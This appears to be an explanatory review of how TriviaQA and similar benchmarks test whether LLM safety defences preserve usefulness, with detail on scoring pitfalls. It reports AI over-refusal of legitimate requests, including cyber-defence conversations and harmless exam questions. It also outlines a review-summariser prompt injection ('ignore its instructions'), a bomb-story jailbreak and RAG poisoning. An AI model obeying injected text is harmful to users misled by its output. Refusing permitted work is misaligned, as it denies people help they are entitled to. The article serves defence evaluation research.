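# Using TriviaQA and similar factual question-answering tests to check that safety defences preserve a language model's usefulness

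## Why does a safety evaluation include a trivia quiz?

A safety defence is any change to a language model, or to the system around it, meant to stop harmful or hijacked outputs. Such a change can also make the model less useful for ordinary tasks, so a paper that presents a defence usually reports both how much it reduces successful attacks and how well the model still does on tasks unrelated to attacks. For the second check, some papers use TriviaQA, a 2017 collection of trivia questions with known answers that was originally used to test question-answering systems.

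Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. *You Can’t Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants bomb-making instructions and asks the model for a story about how to make a bomb. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes for somebody else. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that summarises product reviews. A malicious reviewer adds a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and output that the product is very bad, and shoppers then see that claim in the summary.

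The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that get the outcome the attacker wants. If an attacker sends 100 stories meant to elicit bomb-making instructions and 30 of the responses contain real instructions, the ASR is 30%. Defenders want to lower it. The ASR depends on the harmful requests in the test and on who or what judges the responses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels, and the best agreed with the humans on 82% of responses from undefended models.

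A bigger difficulty is that a system can get a perfect ASR by refusing every prompt, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) points out. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about building rules from a store of documents, some of which an attacker had poisoned. With every defensive layer switched on, the ASR was 0.000, but the assistant answered only 20% of queries and got 16.7% of the poisoned records right. A defence that only kept poisoned material out of the retrieved text would rank lower by ASR, at 0.023, but it answered every query and got 85.7% of the poisoned records right.

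A safety evaluation also needs to measure utility, meaning how well the model does legitimate tasks. Researchers usually report utility as accuracy on a benchmark, so a model that answers 77 of 100 exam questions correctly has a utility of 0.77. For a defence, the important figure is the difference between the model's scores with and without it.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. In an example from Mai and colleagues, a Llama model answered a multiple-choice question about the "NOP sled", a standard computer-security term, but with a jailbreak defence on, it apologised and called the question potentially harmful. Over-refusal also affects people doing legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of them. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering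 Attack Scenarios* (2026), the base model that best resisted attacks, GPT-5.4, also refused 45% of legitimate requests in Chinese.

### Three kinds of defence

What a utility check has to look for depends on what the defence changes.

Some defences change a model's weights by retraining or editing it. Every later answer then comes from the altered model, so evaluators have to test whether it has kept its knowledge and skills.

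An input-changing defence rewrites, perturbs, encodes or adds to the text before it reaches the model. This leaves the model's knowledge intact, but it may garble the question or bury it in other text, which can lead to wrong answers.

A screening defence blocks some inputs or outputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so a trivia quiz measures how many harmless questions or answers the defence blocks.

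Jia and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompt injection. They want defences that modify the prompt or the model to be evaluated on task accuracy, and detectors on their false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs they wrongly flag. False positives can make a system far less useful. In *PIArena* (2026), the detector Attention Tracker held the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 0.01 on one question-answering set, but utility with no attack present was 0.38, compared with 0.99 for the undefended system.

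Some defences fall between these categories. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescales the model's internal activations while it writes, without changing the weights or the prompt. For a utility check, this is closest to a weight change, because the model receives the question unaltered but processes it differently. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* combines a similar intervention with a detector that controls when it is applied. On one model, the detector fired on none of 100 harmless prompts, so over-refusal was 32% both with and without the defence.

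### The alignment tax

Researchers have re-tested capability after safety work since the first attempts to turn raw language models into assistants. They worried that training a model to behave well would make it less capable, and they called this loss an "alignment tax". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the loss matters in practice because developers might not adopt a technique that greatly reduces capability.

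Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the alignment tax of a very mild intervention, a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two Python programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the largest ones, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size, but the formatting of the questions affected scores much more than the prompt did.

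A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) included TriviaQA among seven tests of language, common sense and knowledge. The paper compared raw models with models trained by RLHF, a method in which people pick the better of two responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Small models scored much worse after RLHF, a loss the paper calls severe "alignment taxes". With no solved examples in the prompt, the two largest RLHF models beat their raw counterparts on every test except TriviaQA.

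That exception is easy to miss, because the paper's headline claim is that alignment training has "essentially no cost to performance", and its summary plot shows the mean of all seven tests, which hides a loss on one. The exception is also hard to interpret, because the large models may have lost some facts or changed how they answer. Bai and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning narrows the range of things a model tends to write, so a rigidly formatted test may accept only answers the model would now rarely give. Their warning is about evaluations in general, but it could plainly apply to a quiz that expects a bare name.

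Recent measurements on newer models mostly find that safety training reduces general ability only slightly. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a six-test average of 66.3 for Llama 3.1 8B before safety training and between 65.0 and 66.4 after training with each of three existing methods. Those tests presented questions as plain text to be continued, without the markers that signal a chat, and the paper notes that this bypasses the part of safety training tied to the chat format. The steady scores are therefore good evidence that the model kept its underlying abilities, but weaker evidence about the assistant people talk to. *ReSI* (2026) trained four models. For three of them, accuracy on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam described below) changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points, while the fourth lost more. These results come from single runs.

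In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to give trusted instructions priority over untrusted ones. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, stayed at 0.83, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 0.93 to 0.94. But its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, declines that the exam scores alone would not have shown.

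### What jailbreak defences cost

Mai and colleagues asked what existing jailbreak defences do to a model's performance, and built a benchmark, USEBench, to find out. They tested seven defences on seven models, though not in every combination. For utility they took 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. For safety they ran six jailbreak methods on 520 harmful requests. For over-refusal they used 500 prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. (Half of those 500 carry the label "controversial" rather than "harmless", so a few of the refusals may be defensible.)

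Defences that change the model's input reduced accuracy the most. Llama 2 answered 31% of the exam questions correctly with no defence. That fell to 2% with PAT, which adds an optimised string of text to the prompt, and to 3% with ICD, which adds examples of the model refusing dangerous requests. The effect of a defence depends on the model, though, as the same ICD examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 77% to 82%, perhaps because it reasoned at greater length.

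Two results for weight-changing defences show how accuracy can mislead. Llama 3's accuracy fell only from 66% to 62% after a form of safety fine-tuning abbreviated CST, but its false refusals rose from 19% to 95%. Mistral 7B v0.2's accuracy rose from 18% to 50% after SafeUnlearn, a method for removing harmful knowledge. The gain came from keeping to the requested format, not from greater ability, because the researchers had marked any answer outside that format as wrong.

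To rank the defences, Mai and colleagues combined accuracy (ACC), attack success and the false refusal rate (FRR) into one number:

$$\text{USEIndex} = \sqrt[3]{\text{ACC} \times (1-\text{ASR}) \times (1-\text{FRR})}$$

A system that refuses everything scores zero, as it should. SafeUnlearn had the highest average, 0.65, barely above the 0.63 for no defence, and CST had the lowest, 0.31. But these averages cover different models, because SafeUnlearn ran on only two of the seven and CST only on Llama 3. Recomputing the undefended score from the study's tables gives about 0.49 for SafeUnlearn's two models and about 0.81 for Llama 3. Measured against the same models without a defence, SafeUnlearn helped far more than the ranking suggests, partly through the formatting gain, and CST did far more damage.

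In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) then tested eleven defences on six open models and added running costs to the list of side effects. They observe that papers proposing defences have typically measured only some of these effects. Their clearest example of a defence improving safety but increasing refusals is Self-Defend, which has the model scrutinise a request before answering. On Gemma 2, it cut the share of unsafe prompts accepted from 11% to zero, but the model then refused outright more than half of the safe prompts that sounded suspicious.

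The two studies' results differ on the perplexity filter, a defence that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Mai and colleagues found no added refusals on any model, while Zhang and colleagues found very high refusal rates on ordinary user questions. The filter's threshold or the choice of questions may explain the difference. Either way, a filter that adds no refusals on one set of harmless prompts can add many on another.

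### Why trivia, and what else authors use

A trivia quiz is practical because its questions and answers are short, so running thousands of them takes little compute. The answers are known in advance, so nobody has to judge the responses. A fixed answer key also gives an absolute score. Jia and colleagues criticise defence papers that rely on win rates, where a judge compares each response with that of a reference model. They point out that the defended and undefended models may have similar win rates because both are equally poor. On a quiz, scores of 20% for both models would reveal this.

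Trivia also has nothing to do with safety. When a defended model refuses a question about NOP sleds, someone might call that reasonable caution. There is no safety reason to refuse to name a river, so a lower trivia score is harder to excuse. But harmless-sounding questions are a poor test for over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that defences refused prompts with alarming words more often than everyday user questions, so a model could do well on trivia and still refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

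*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports comparable results on TriviaQA and two other tests after safety training. Many papers use other checks, and the common ones measure quite different things.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts, when the model gets no documents to consult |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects |
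| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems in words |
| AlpacaEval | Quality of open-ended responses, as judged by another model against a reference |
| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit |
| XSTest | Over-refusal, with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast |

Recent papers combine these tests in different ways. *SoK* (2026) compared 16 jailbreak defences and measured utility with XSTest. Dang and colleagues used XSTest and a similar set to measure over-refusal, and AlpacaEval to measure general usefulness. *ShallowDefend* includes MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval among its six tests, and *ReSI* uses IFEval, XSTest and MMLU-Pro. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) used MMLU, GPQA and AIME. MMLU and its variants appear often in these papers, as does XSTest, but the sample is too small to show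 how common they are overall. TriviaQA is one option among several. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues used it in 2024, while Guo and colleagues, continuing the same line of work in 2026, reported GPQA and AIME.

*MINE* (2026) used Inj-TriviaQA, a prompt-injection benchmark built on trivia questions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 40% on it with no defence and 94% with the paper's defence. Accuracy on this benchmark rises when a defence stops the attacks, so it measures protection under attack and cannot replace a test of ordinary use.

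## How is a closed-book TriviaQA test run and scored?

TriviaQA began as a test of reading. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, wanted questions that people had written without a particular passage in front of them, so they collected question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They dropped questions of fewer than four words, which were generally too simple or too vague. One of the remaining questions asks which 1961 commando film took its inspiration from the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. (The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*.)

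The researchers collected the documents afterwards. They entered each question, without its answer, into Bing, removed trivia sites from the results and downloaded the top ten remaining pages. They also used a program to identify Wikipedia topics mentioned in the question, and added the articles on those topics. Then they discarded every document that did not contain the answer. This left 95,956 question-answer pairs and 662,659 documents, averaging about 2,900 words each. They also released an unfiltered version with 110,495 pairs.

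The filter is crude because a page can contain the right name without supporting the answer. Using only the documents, a human annotator correctly answered about 80% of the questions with Wikipedia articles and 75% of those with web pages. The paper reports these figures as human performance, but they measure how well a person can answer with the documents at hand, not how many trivia questions a person or a model should get right from memory.

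Joshi and colleagues randomly split the pairs into training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%) sets. Newer software usually calls the development set the "validation" set. The test answers are private, so most researchers report scores on the development set.

Many answers have several correct names. When an answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, the answer key also includes the alternative names that Wikipedia records for the article, which the dataset calls aliases. In a sample of 200 questions, about 93% of the answers were such titles. Answers that are numbers or free phrases have only one accepted form.

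### Taking the documents away

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, turned this reading test into a memory test by giving the model the question without the documents. They called this "closed-book question answering" and compared it to an exam for which a student has to memorise the material beforehand. The model has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in its weights during training.

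They trained several sizes of T5, a Google language model, to give short answers to such questions. On the TriviaQA development set, accuracy rose from 23.8% for the 220-million-parameter version to 42.3% for the 11-billion-parameter version. Extra training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the larger model's score to 51.0%. Bigger models and more practice on facts both improved accuracy, which is roughly what one would hope to see from a test of stored facts.

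*NanoKnow* (2026) tested small language models on questions from two datasets other than TriviaQA, and every model was much more accurate with a passage containing the answer than without one. The relative gain was smaller for larger models, which had memorised more. A defence could therefore erase many facts from a model without lowering its score much on a test that supplies the documents.

Some current software runs TriviaQA as an open-book test. EvalScope's *TriviaQA* page describes a version that gives the model Wikipedia text along with each question, with prompts averaging about 54,000 characters. The shortest prompt is 339 characters, mostly instructions, so at least one question comes with almost no supporting text. A results table that lists only "TriviaQA" therefore doesn't show whether the test was closed-book.

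### One run, step by step

lm-evaluation-harness is a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks. Its *Trivia QA* page describes the task as generating an answer "based on the question", which makes it closed-book. A run involves a series of choices, most of which can move the score.

The evaluator first chooses the questions. Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, offers a version of TriviaQA called "rc.nocontext", which leaves out the documents. It has 17,944 validation questions, but almost 8,000 of them appear to be repeats, left over from questions that were listed once with Wikipedia evidence and again with web evidence. Joshi and colleagues list 7,993 development questions with Wikipedia evidence and 9,951 with web evidence, which add up to 17,944. The web questions across all three splits add up to 95,956, the number of pairs in the whole filtered dataset,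 so the Wikipedia questions appear to be a subset of the web questions.

This has little effect on the average, but it makes the score look more precise than it is. The harness's *Metrics* page gives the standard error of a mean as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Counting the repeats as new questions makes that error about a quarter too small.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question. The harness's *Task Configuration Reference* gives zero as the default number of examples. An evaluator who wants more can draw them at random or take the first few from a chosen split, and the program separates them with blank lines. The examples teach the model few of the facts it will need, but they show it the answer format, so a model that has seen five questions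 answered with bare names is likely to reply with a bare name.

A chat model's input should also include special markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. In lm-evaluation-harness, the evaluator can choose to apply the chat template that adds these markers, add a system instruction telling the model how to behave, and start the model's reply with words such as "The answer is:". The template matters when testing a safety defence, because a run without it, like those in *ShallowDefend*, can miss refusals and hedges that users of the chat assistant would see.

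The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Roberts and colleagues took the most probable token at each step, which makes the run repeatable. If the evaluator instead samples from the probable tokens, the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The harness also lets the evaluator set a maximum length and "stop strings", pieces of text at which the model stops writing. For example, using a line break as a stop string limits the reply to one line.

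Before grading, the program usually cleans up the reply. Roberts and colleagues lowercased both the reply and the accepted answers, then removed punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". In lm-evaluation-harness, ignoring case and ignoring punctuation are options for each task, according to the *Scoring & Metrics* guide. Hugging Face's exact-match function is case-sensitive by default, while NVIDIA's always converts to lower case and strips punctuation. So if the key says "Harrow", a reply of "harrow" can fail under one program and pass under another, even though both scores are called "exact match".

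Finally, the program compares the cleaned reply with each accepted answer. In the simplest case, a reply that matches any of them scores 1 and any other reply scores 0. The model's accuracy is the average score over all the questions.

### Four ways to grade a reply

The *Standard Scorers* page in the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes functions for all four common grading rules.

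**Exact match** requires the whole reply, after clean-up, to be identical to an accepted answer.

**Token F1** gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the cleaned reply $r$ has $|r|$ words, an accepted answer $a$ has $|a|$ words, and the two have $c$ words in common. Precision $P$ is the share of the reply's words that appear in the answer, and recall $R$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reply. The score is their harmonic mean:

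$$P = \frac{c}{|r|}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{|a|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{|r|+|a|}$$

With several accepted answers, the usual practice is to keep the highest score.

**Containment match** requires only that an accepted answer appear somewhere in the reply. Inspect's version, `includes()`, ignores case by default.

**Grading by a model** means that a second language model reads the reply and the accepted answer, then judges whether the reply contains the right fact.

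A question on EvalScope's page shows how much the scoring rule matters: "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" The accepted answers include "Sunset Boulevard", "Sunset Blvd" and the misspelling "Sunset Bulevard". The table shows scores for three correct replies, using the clean-up from Roberts and colleagues for exact match and F1. The last column gives the verdict a competent grader should reach.

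| Reply | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset Boulevard | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| The musical was Sunset Boulevard. | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Sunset Boulevard. Please use this information responsibly. | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |

All three replies show that the model knows the fact, but exact match gives credit only for the first. If a defence made the model add that disclaimer to every reply, its exact-match score would fall to zero even though it still knew the same facts.

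Token F1 reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. The last reply contains both words of the answer, so recall is 1. But only two of the seven words in the cleaned reply match, so precision is 2/7 and F1 is 4/9, or about 0.44. Token F1 can also score a wrong reply above a right one. "Hollywood Boulevard" shares one of its two words with the accepted answer, so it scores 0.50, higher than the correct reply with a disclaimer.

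The earlier settings affect how these rules score a reply. If the evaluator has the model stop at the first full stop, the third reply ends before its disclaimer and passes exact match, but the second still fails. Evaluators can also ask for the answer in a fixed format. EvalScope's instruction, which contains a stray "Keep your", tells the model to end with a line that starts with "ANSWER:", and Inspect has a function that extracts whatever follows that word. This works for long replies, but a model that ignores the format loses the mark even if its answer is right. Inspect records an invalid format as the reason and labels empty replies separately, so an evaluator can tell these failures apart from wrong answers.

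### Faults in the answer key and the rules

The most common complaint about string matching is that it rejects correct answers missing from the key. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 replies that their scoring had marked wrong. Three were valid answers missing from the key, in another three the key itself was wrong, and 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". A model that writes freely can phrase a correct answer in many more ways than the system they tested, which copied its answers from documents.

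Roberts and colleagues suspected this and checked by hand 150 answers that had been marked wrong. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, so the rates may not carry over to TriviaQA. Only 62% of the answers were actually wrong. In 20 cases the model had phrased the right answer differently, and in another 20 the answer key was incomplete. For example, the key for a question about where the US launches space shuttles listed only "Florida", and the model had named the Kennedy Space Center's launch complex. The remaining 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. After correcting for these problems, the researchers put the model's accuracy at 57.8%, compared with about 35% under exact match.

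TriviaQA's aliases reduce this problem but introduce other errors. The accepted answers for the Lloyd Webber question include "West Sunset Boulevard", a road in Los Angeles, apparently because the program that gathered the aliases found the article on the street instead of the one on the musical. In a collection of TriviaQA questions on Hugging Face, the accepted answers to a question about a Google service are terms from the physics of waves, such as "Periodic wave", so a model that correctly names the service may well get no credit. For another question there, about an age, the only accepted answer is "Nine years". A reply of "9" therefore fails exact match, token F1 and containment, though a grading model would probably accept it.

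Some answers also go out of date. One Natural Questions item asks who the secretary of state for Northern Ireland is, and the answer depends on the year. TriviaQA has some questions like this too, since Joshi and colleagues had their annotator disregard phrases such as "this year". A newer model may be marked wrong on such a question because it has learned a more recent answer.

Containment match errs in the opposite direction, giving credit where the model has shown no knowledge. If the accepted answer is *Sunset Boulevard*, the replies "It was *Evita*, *Cats* or *Sunset Boulevard*" and "It was not *Sunset Boulevard*" both pass. Inspect's version looks for matching letters rather than whole words, so a longer word that contains the answer also counts. One question asks which English public school shares its name with a farm implement, and the key accepts "Harrow". The reply "That's a harrowing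 question, but I'd say Eton" would count as correct.

An accepted answer can appear in the question itself. Joshi and colleagues print a question that asks for Madame Bovary's first name, which is Emma. If the key also accepted "Madame Bovary" as another name for the character, a model could be marked correct just by repeating the question. A defence that makes the model restate the request before answering would then raise its score.

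Grading by a language model avoids most of these accidents, and some recent work, such as *NanoKnow*, reports accuracy judged this way. But the grader usually treats the answer key as correct, so errors in the key remain a problem. The grader can also make mistakes, and replacing it with a newer model may change the scores.

Scoring faults that depend on how the model phrases its replies distort a test of a defence the most. For example, a rule that marks down long replies skews the comparison if the defence makes replies longer. A wrong answer in the answer key matters less because the model loses the same mark with the defence on and off, so the error mostly cancels out when the evaluator compares the two scores.

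### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Even the number of questions varies from one version of TriviaQA to another.

| Set of questions | Size |
|---|---|
| Development questions with Wikipedia evidence (EvalScope) | 7,993 |
| Test set in aiXamine | 9,280 |
| Development questions with web evidence (Joshi and colleagues) | 9,951 |
| "Test" set common in closed-book research | 11,313 |
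| Validation set without documents (Hugging Face) | 17,944 |
| Validation set in TensorFlow's copy | 18,669 |

*Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) is among the papers that use the set of 11,313 questions, which is the public development set of the unfiltered release under a different name. Researchers who use this set hold back about a tenth of the training questions as a new development set. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes the copy with 18,669 questions. aiXamine's *TriviaQA* page documents a test within a larger suite of model evaluations.

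The choice of questions can affect the score as much as a large change in the model. Roberts and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% on the public development set and 50.1% on the official test for questions with Wikipedia evidence. One likely reason is that the development set is unfiltered, so it includes questions for which the original search found no page containing the answer, and those probably concern more obscure facts.

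The same problem affects scores for newer models. LLM Reference, a website that collects published results, lists exact-match scores of 84.5 for Llama 2 34B and 82.9 for DeepSeek-V3, both with five examples in the prompt. These scores may not be comparable, because the Llama score is for the Wikipedia subset and the DeepSeek entry names no subset. They therefore don't establish that Llama 2 34B, a mid-sized model from 2023, knew more trivia than DeepSeek-V3, a far larger one from the end of 2024. The site also lists results with 64 examples in the prompt.

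Papers on defences often use only a sample of the questions to save time. For a model that gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with a random sample of 500 questions and about 1 point with all 7,993 Wikipedia questions. EvalScope's example command runs only ten questions, so each answer moves the score by 10 points, but the code includes a comment to remove the limit for a formal evaluation.

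Two scores can also have different denominators. aiXamine first has a judge check whether the model admitted that it didn't know, then computes accuracy over only the questions the model tried to answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, which is 70%. A defence then makes it more cautious, and it declines 30 of those questions, 5 that it had got right and 25 that it had got wrong. It now gets 65 right out of 70 attempts, or 93%. The score has risen by 23 points although the model gives fewer correct answers. This may be a fair way to measure honesty about uncertainty, but it would hide over-refusal.

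Comparing scores within one paper is much safer than comparing them across papers, provided the researchers used the same settings throughout. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied layers from models trained for reasoning into ordinary chat models. TriviaQA accuracy changed by between −5.0 and +2.8 points from each chat model's own starting score. Readers can interpret those changes without knowing how the starting scores compare with those in other papers.

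Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Some unlearning papers call TriviaQA a reading-comprehension test, as its creators did, and then report a six-shot score without making clear whether the model had any documents to read. This needs checking, because if the documents were in the prompt, the score is weak evidence of whether unlearning damaged the model's memory for other facts. Tests of reading comprehension and recall are easy to confuse here, since Epoch AI's *TriviaQA* page describes questions paired with evidence and also calls the dataset a good probe of "knowledge coverage".

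A reader can often tell from the length of the documents whether a test was closed-book. At EvalScope's average of 54,000 characters per document, a prompt with six solved examples and a seventh question would take up about 380,000 characters, or very roughly 95,000 tokens. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for unlearning facts about famous people on two models, one of which was the original Llama 3. That model could read only about 8,000 tokens at once, so a six-shot TriviaQA score for a model like this is almost certainly closed-book, unless the researchers cut each document to a few hundred words.

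## What does a trivia score say about the knowledge a model has kept?

There is good evidence that models answer closed-book questions from facts stored in their weights. But TriviaQA mostly covers well-known facts, and models store many facts they fail to express. Suppose a model scores 70% on TriviaQA without a defence. If it also scores 70% with the defence, readers usually conclude that it has kept its knowledge, which assumes that its answers come from the weights and that the quiz covers a fair sample of the facts stored there. If the score falls to 60%, they usually conclude that the defence destroyed some knowledge, which assumes that the model can express every fact it stores.

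### Damage to the weights shows up early in recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether a model's trivia answers depend on its training text. They trained one language model on a large collection of web text and a second on the same text without the documents relevant to some TriviaQA questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few. So a model's trivia score reflects facts it learned in training, and a model that was good at guessing but lacked those facts would score much lower.

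In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested whether damaging a model's weights harms its recall. They used pruning, which deletes the weights that matter least to the model's outputs, and compared closed-book questions with questions that came with a passage containing the answer. In one test the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, so the model could succeed only by reading the passage. The table shows how many weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by 5% of its starting value (from 60% to 57%, for example).

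| Test | Where the model can find the answer | Share of weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Memory or prompt | 50% |
| Natural Questions with a passage | Memory or prompt | 60% |
| Questions with a made-up answer in the passage | Prompt | 70% |

Models trained from scratch at different sizes showed the same pattern. As size decreased, recall declined well before the ability to use information in the prompt. If a defence does general damage to a model's weights, closed-book trivia should therefore reveal it sooner than a reading test, and a steady trivia score is fair evidence against that sort of damage.

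Pruning is a blunt change, though, and safety training usually makes smaller, more targeted ones. Quantization, another blunt change, stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that quantization usually impaired factual recall, especially in the smaller models of a family, but using fewer digits did not always make recall worse, and sometimes recall improved. A trivia score is therefore a poor gauge of how much a defence has changed the weights.

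### Facts a model stores but does not express

A model can fail to give an answer that it has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens by looking at how a model ranks many possible answers to a question, instead of grading only one reply. Let $C$ be the set of correct answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones, and $S(a)$ a score for how strongly the model favours answer $a$. Their measure of knowledge is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

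$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbb{1}\left[S(c) > S(w)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For "expressed" knowledge, $S$ can use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, either when producing the answer or when judging whether a proposed answer is true. For "internal" knowledge, $S$ comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct.

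One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B was far more likely to answer "BMW" than "Volvo". The two correct and four wrong candidate answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them put three pairs in the right order ($K = 0.375$), while the probe ranked all eight correctly ($K = 1$).

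The full study used about 1,700 questions, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 1,000 sampled answers per question. For every model, the probe measured more knowledge than the best expressed score did. The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

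A probe may pick up something weaker than knowledge, such as how plausible an answer looks. Gekhman and colleagues tried to limit this by taking the wrong answers from the model's own guesses and keeping the test facts out of the probe's training. The questions covered only four kinds of fact (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), so the 40% figure may not hold for trivia in general.

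In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in larger models by looking only at their outputs. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. Still, the gap is wide enough that a model's trivia score could fall considerably without any loss of stored facts.

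### How a defence could change recall without erasing anything

By reasoning before answering, the reasoning models that Calderon and colleagues tested recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that this happens partly because models often bring up related facts while reasoning, which makes the answer easier to reach. Supplying the same facts in the prompt helped even with reasoning switched off.

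Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured how reasoning affects TriviaQA scores. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, scored 60.1% when it could reason and 45.2% when it had to answer directly. So a defence that merely cut a model's reasoning short might lower its score by many points.

They also trained this model with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA's training questions, rewarding correct answers, and exact matches most. On the test questions, exact match rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. But under a more lenient measure, in which a second model first extracts the answer from the reply, the score rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%. Most of the 27-point gain apparently came from giving answers in a form that counts as an exact match. A defence that made replies less tidy could cause a similar drop in exact match.

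A model's score also depends heavily on how its answer starts. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to continue from. On TriviaQA questions with answers longer than one token, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 77.0% to 89.2%. Some of that gain comes from the hint itself, since anyone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. To check for this, the researchers compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fitted the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, against 50% by chance, so they seem to have recognised some answers they hadn't produced.

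A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average across three quizzes, while a generic opening phrase left Llama 3.1's accuracy unchanged. If this carries over to defences, starting each reply with a stock phrase might barely affect recall, but a defence that disturbed the choice of the first answer word could reduce it a lot.

### Forgetting that reverses

The studies above show that models have knowledge they don't express. Further training can also make a model stop expressing facts it still holds, which matters when reading a defence paper. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly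 100% to about 10%.

At each stage, the researchers briefly retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This could restore the model's ability to answer such questions without giving it the test answers. Accuracy after retraining was still nearly 100% for the copy from step 150 and about 96% for the copy from the end of training. The model had kept almost all of the facts but had mostly lost the ability to apply them to the task.

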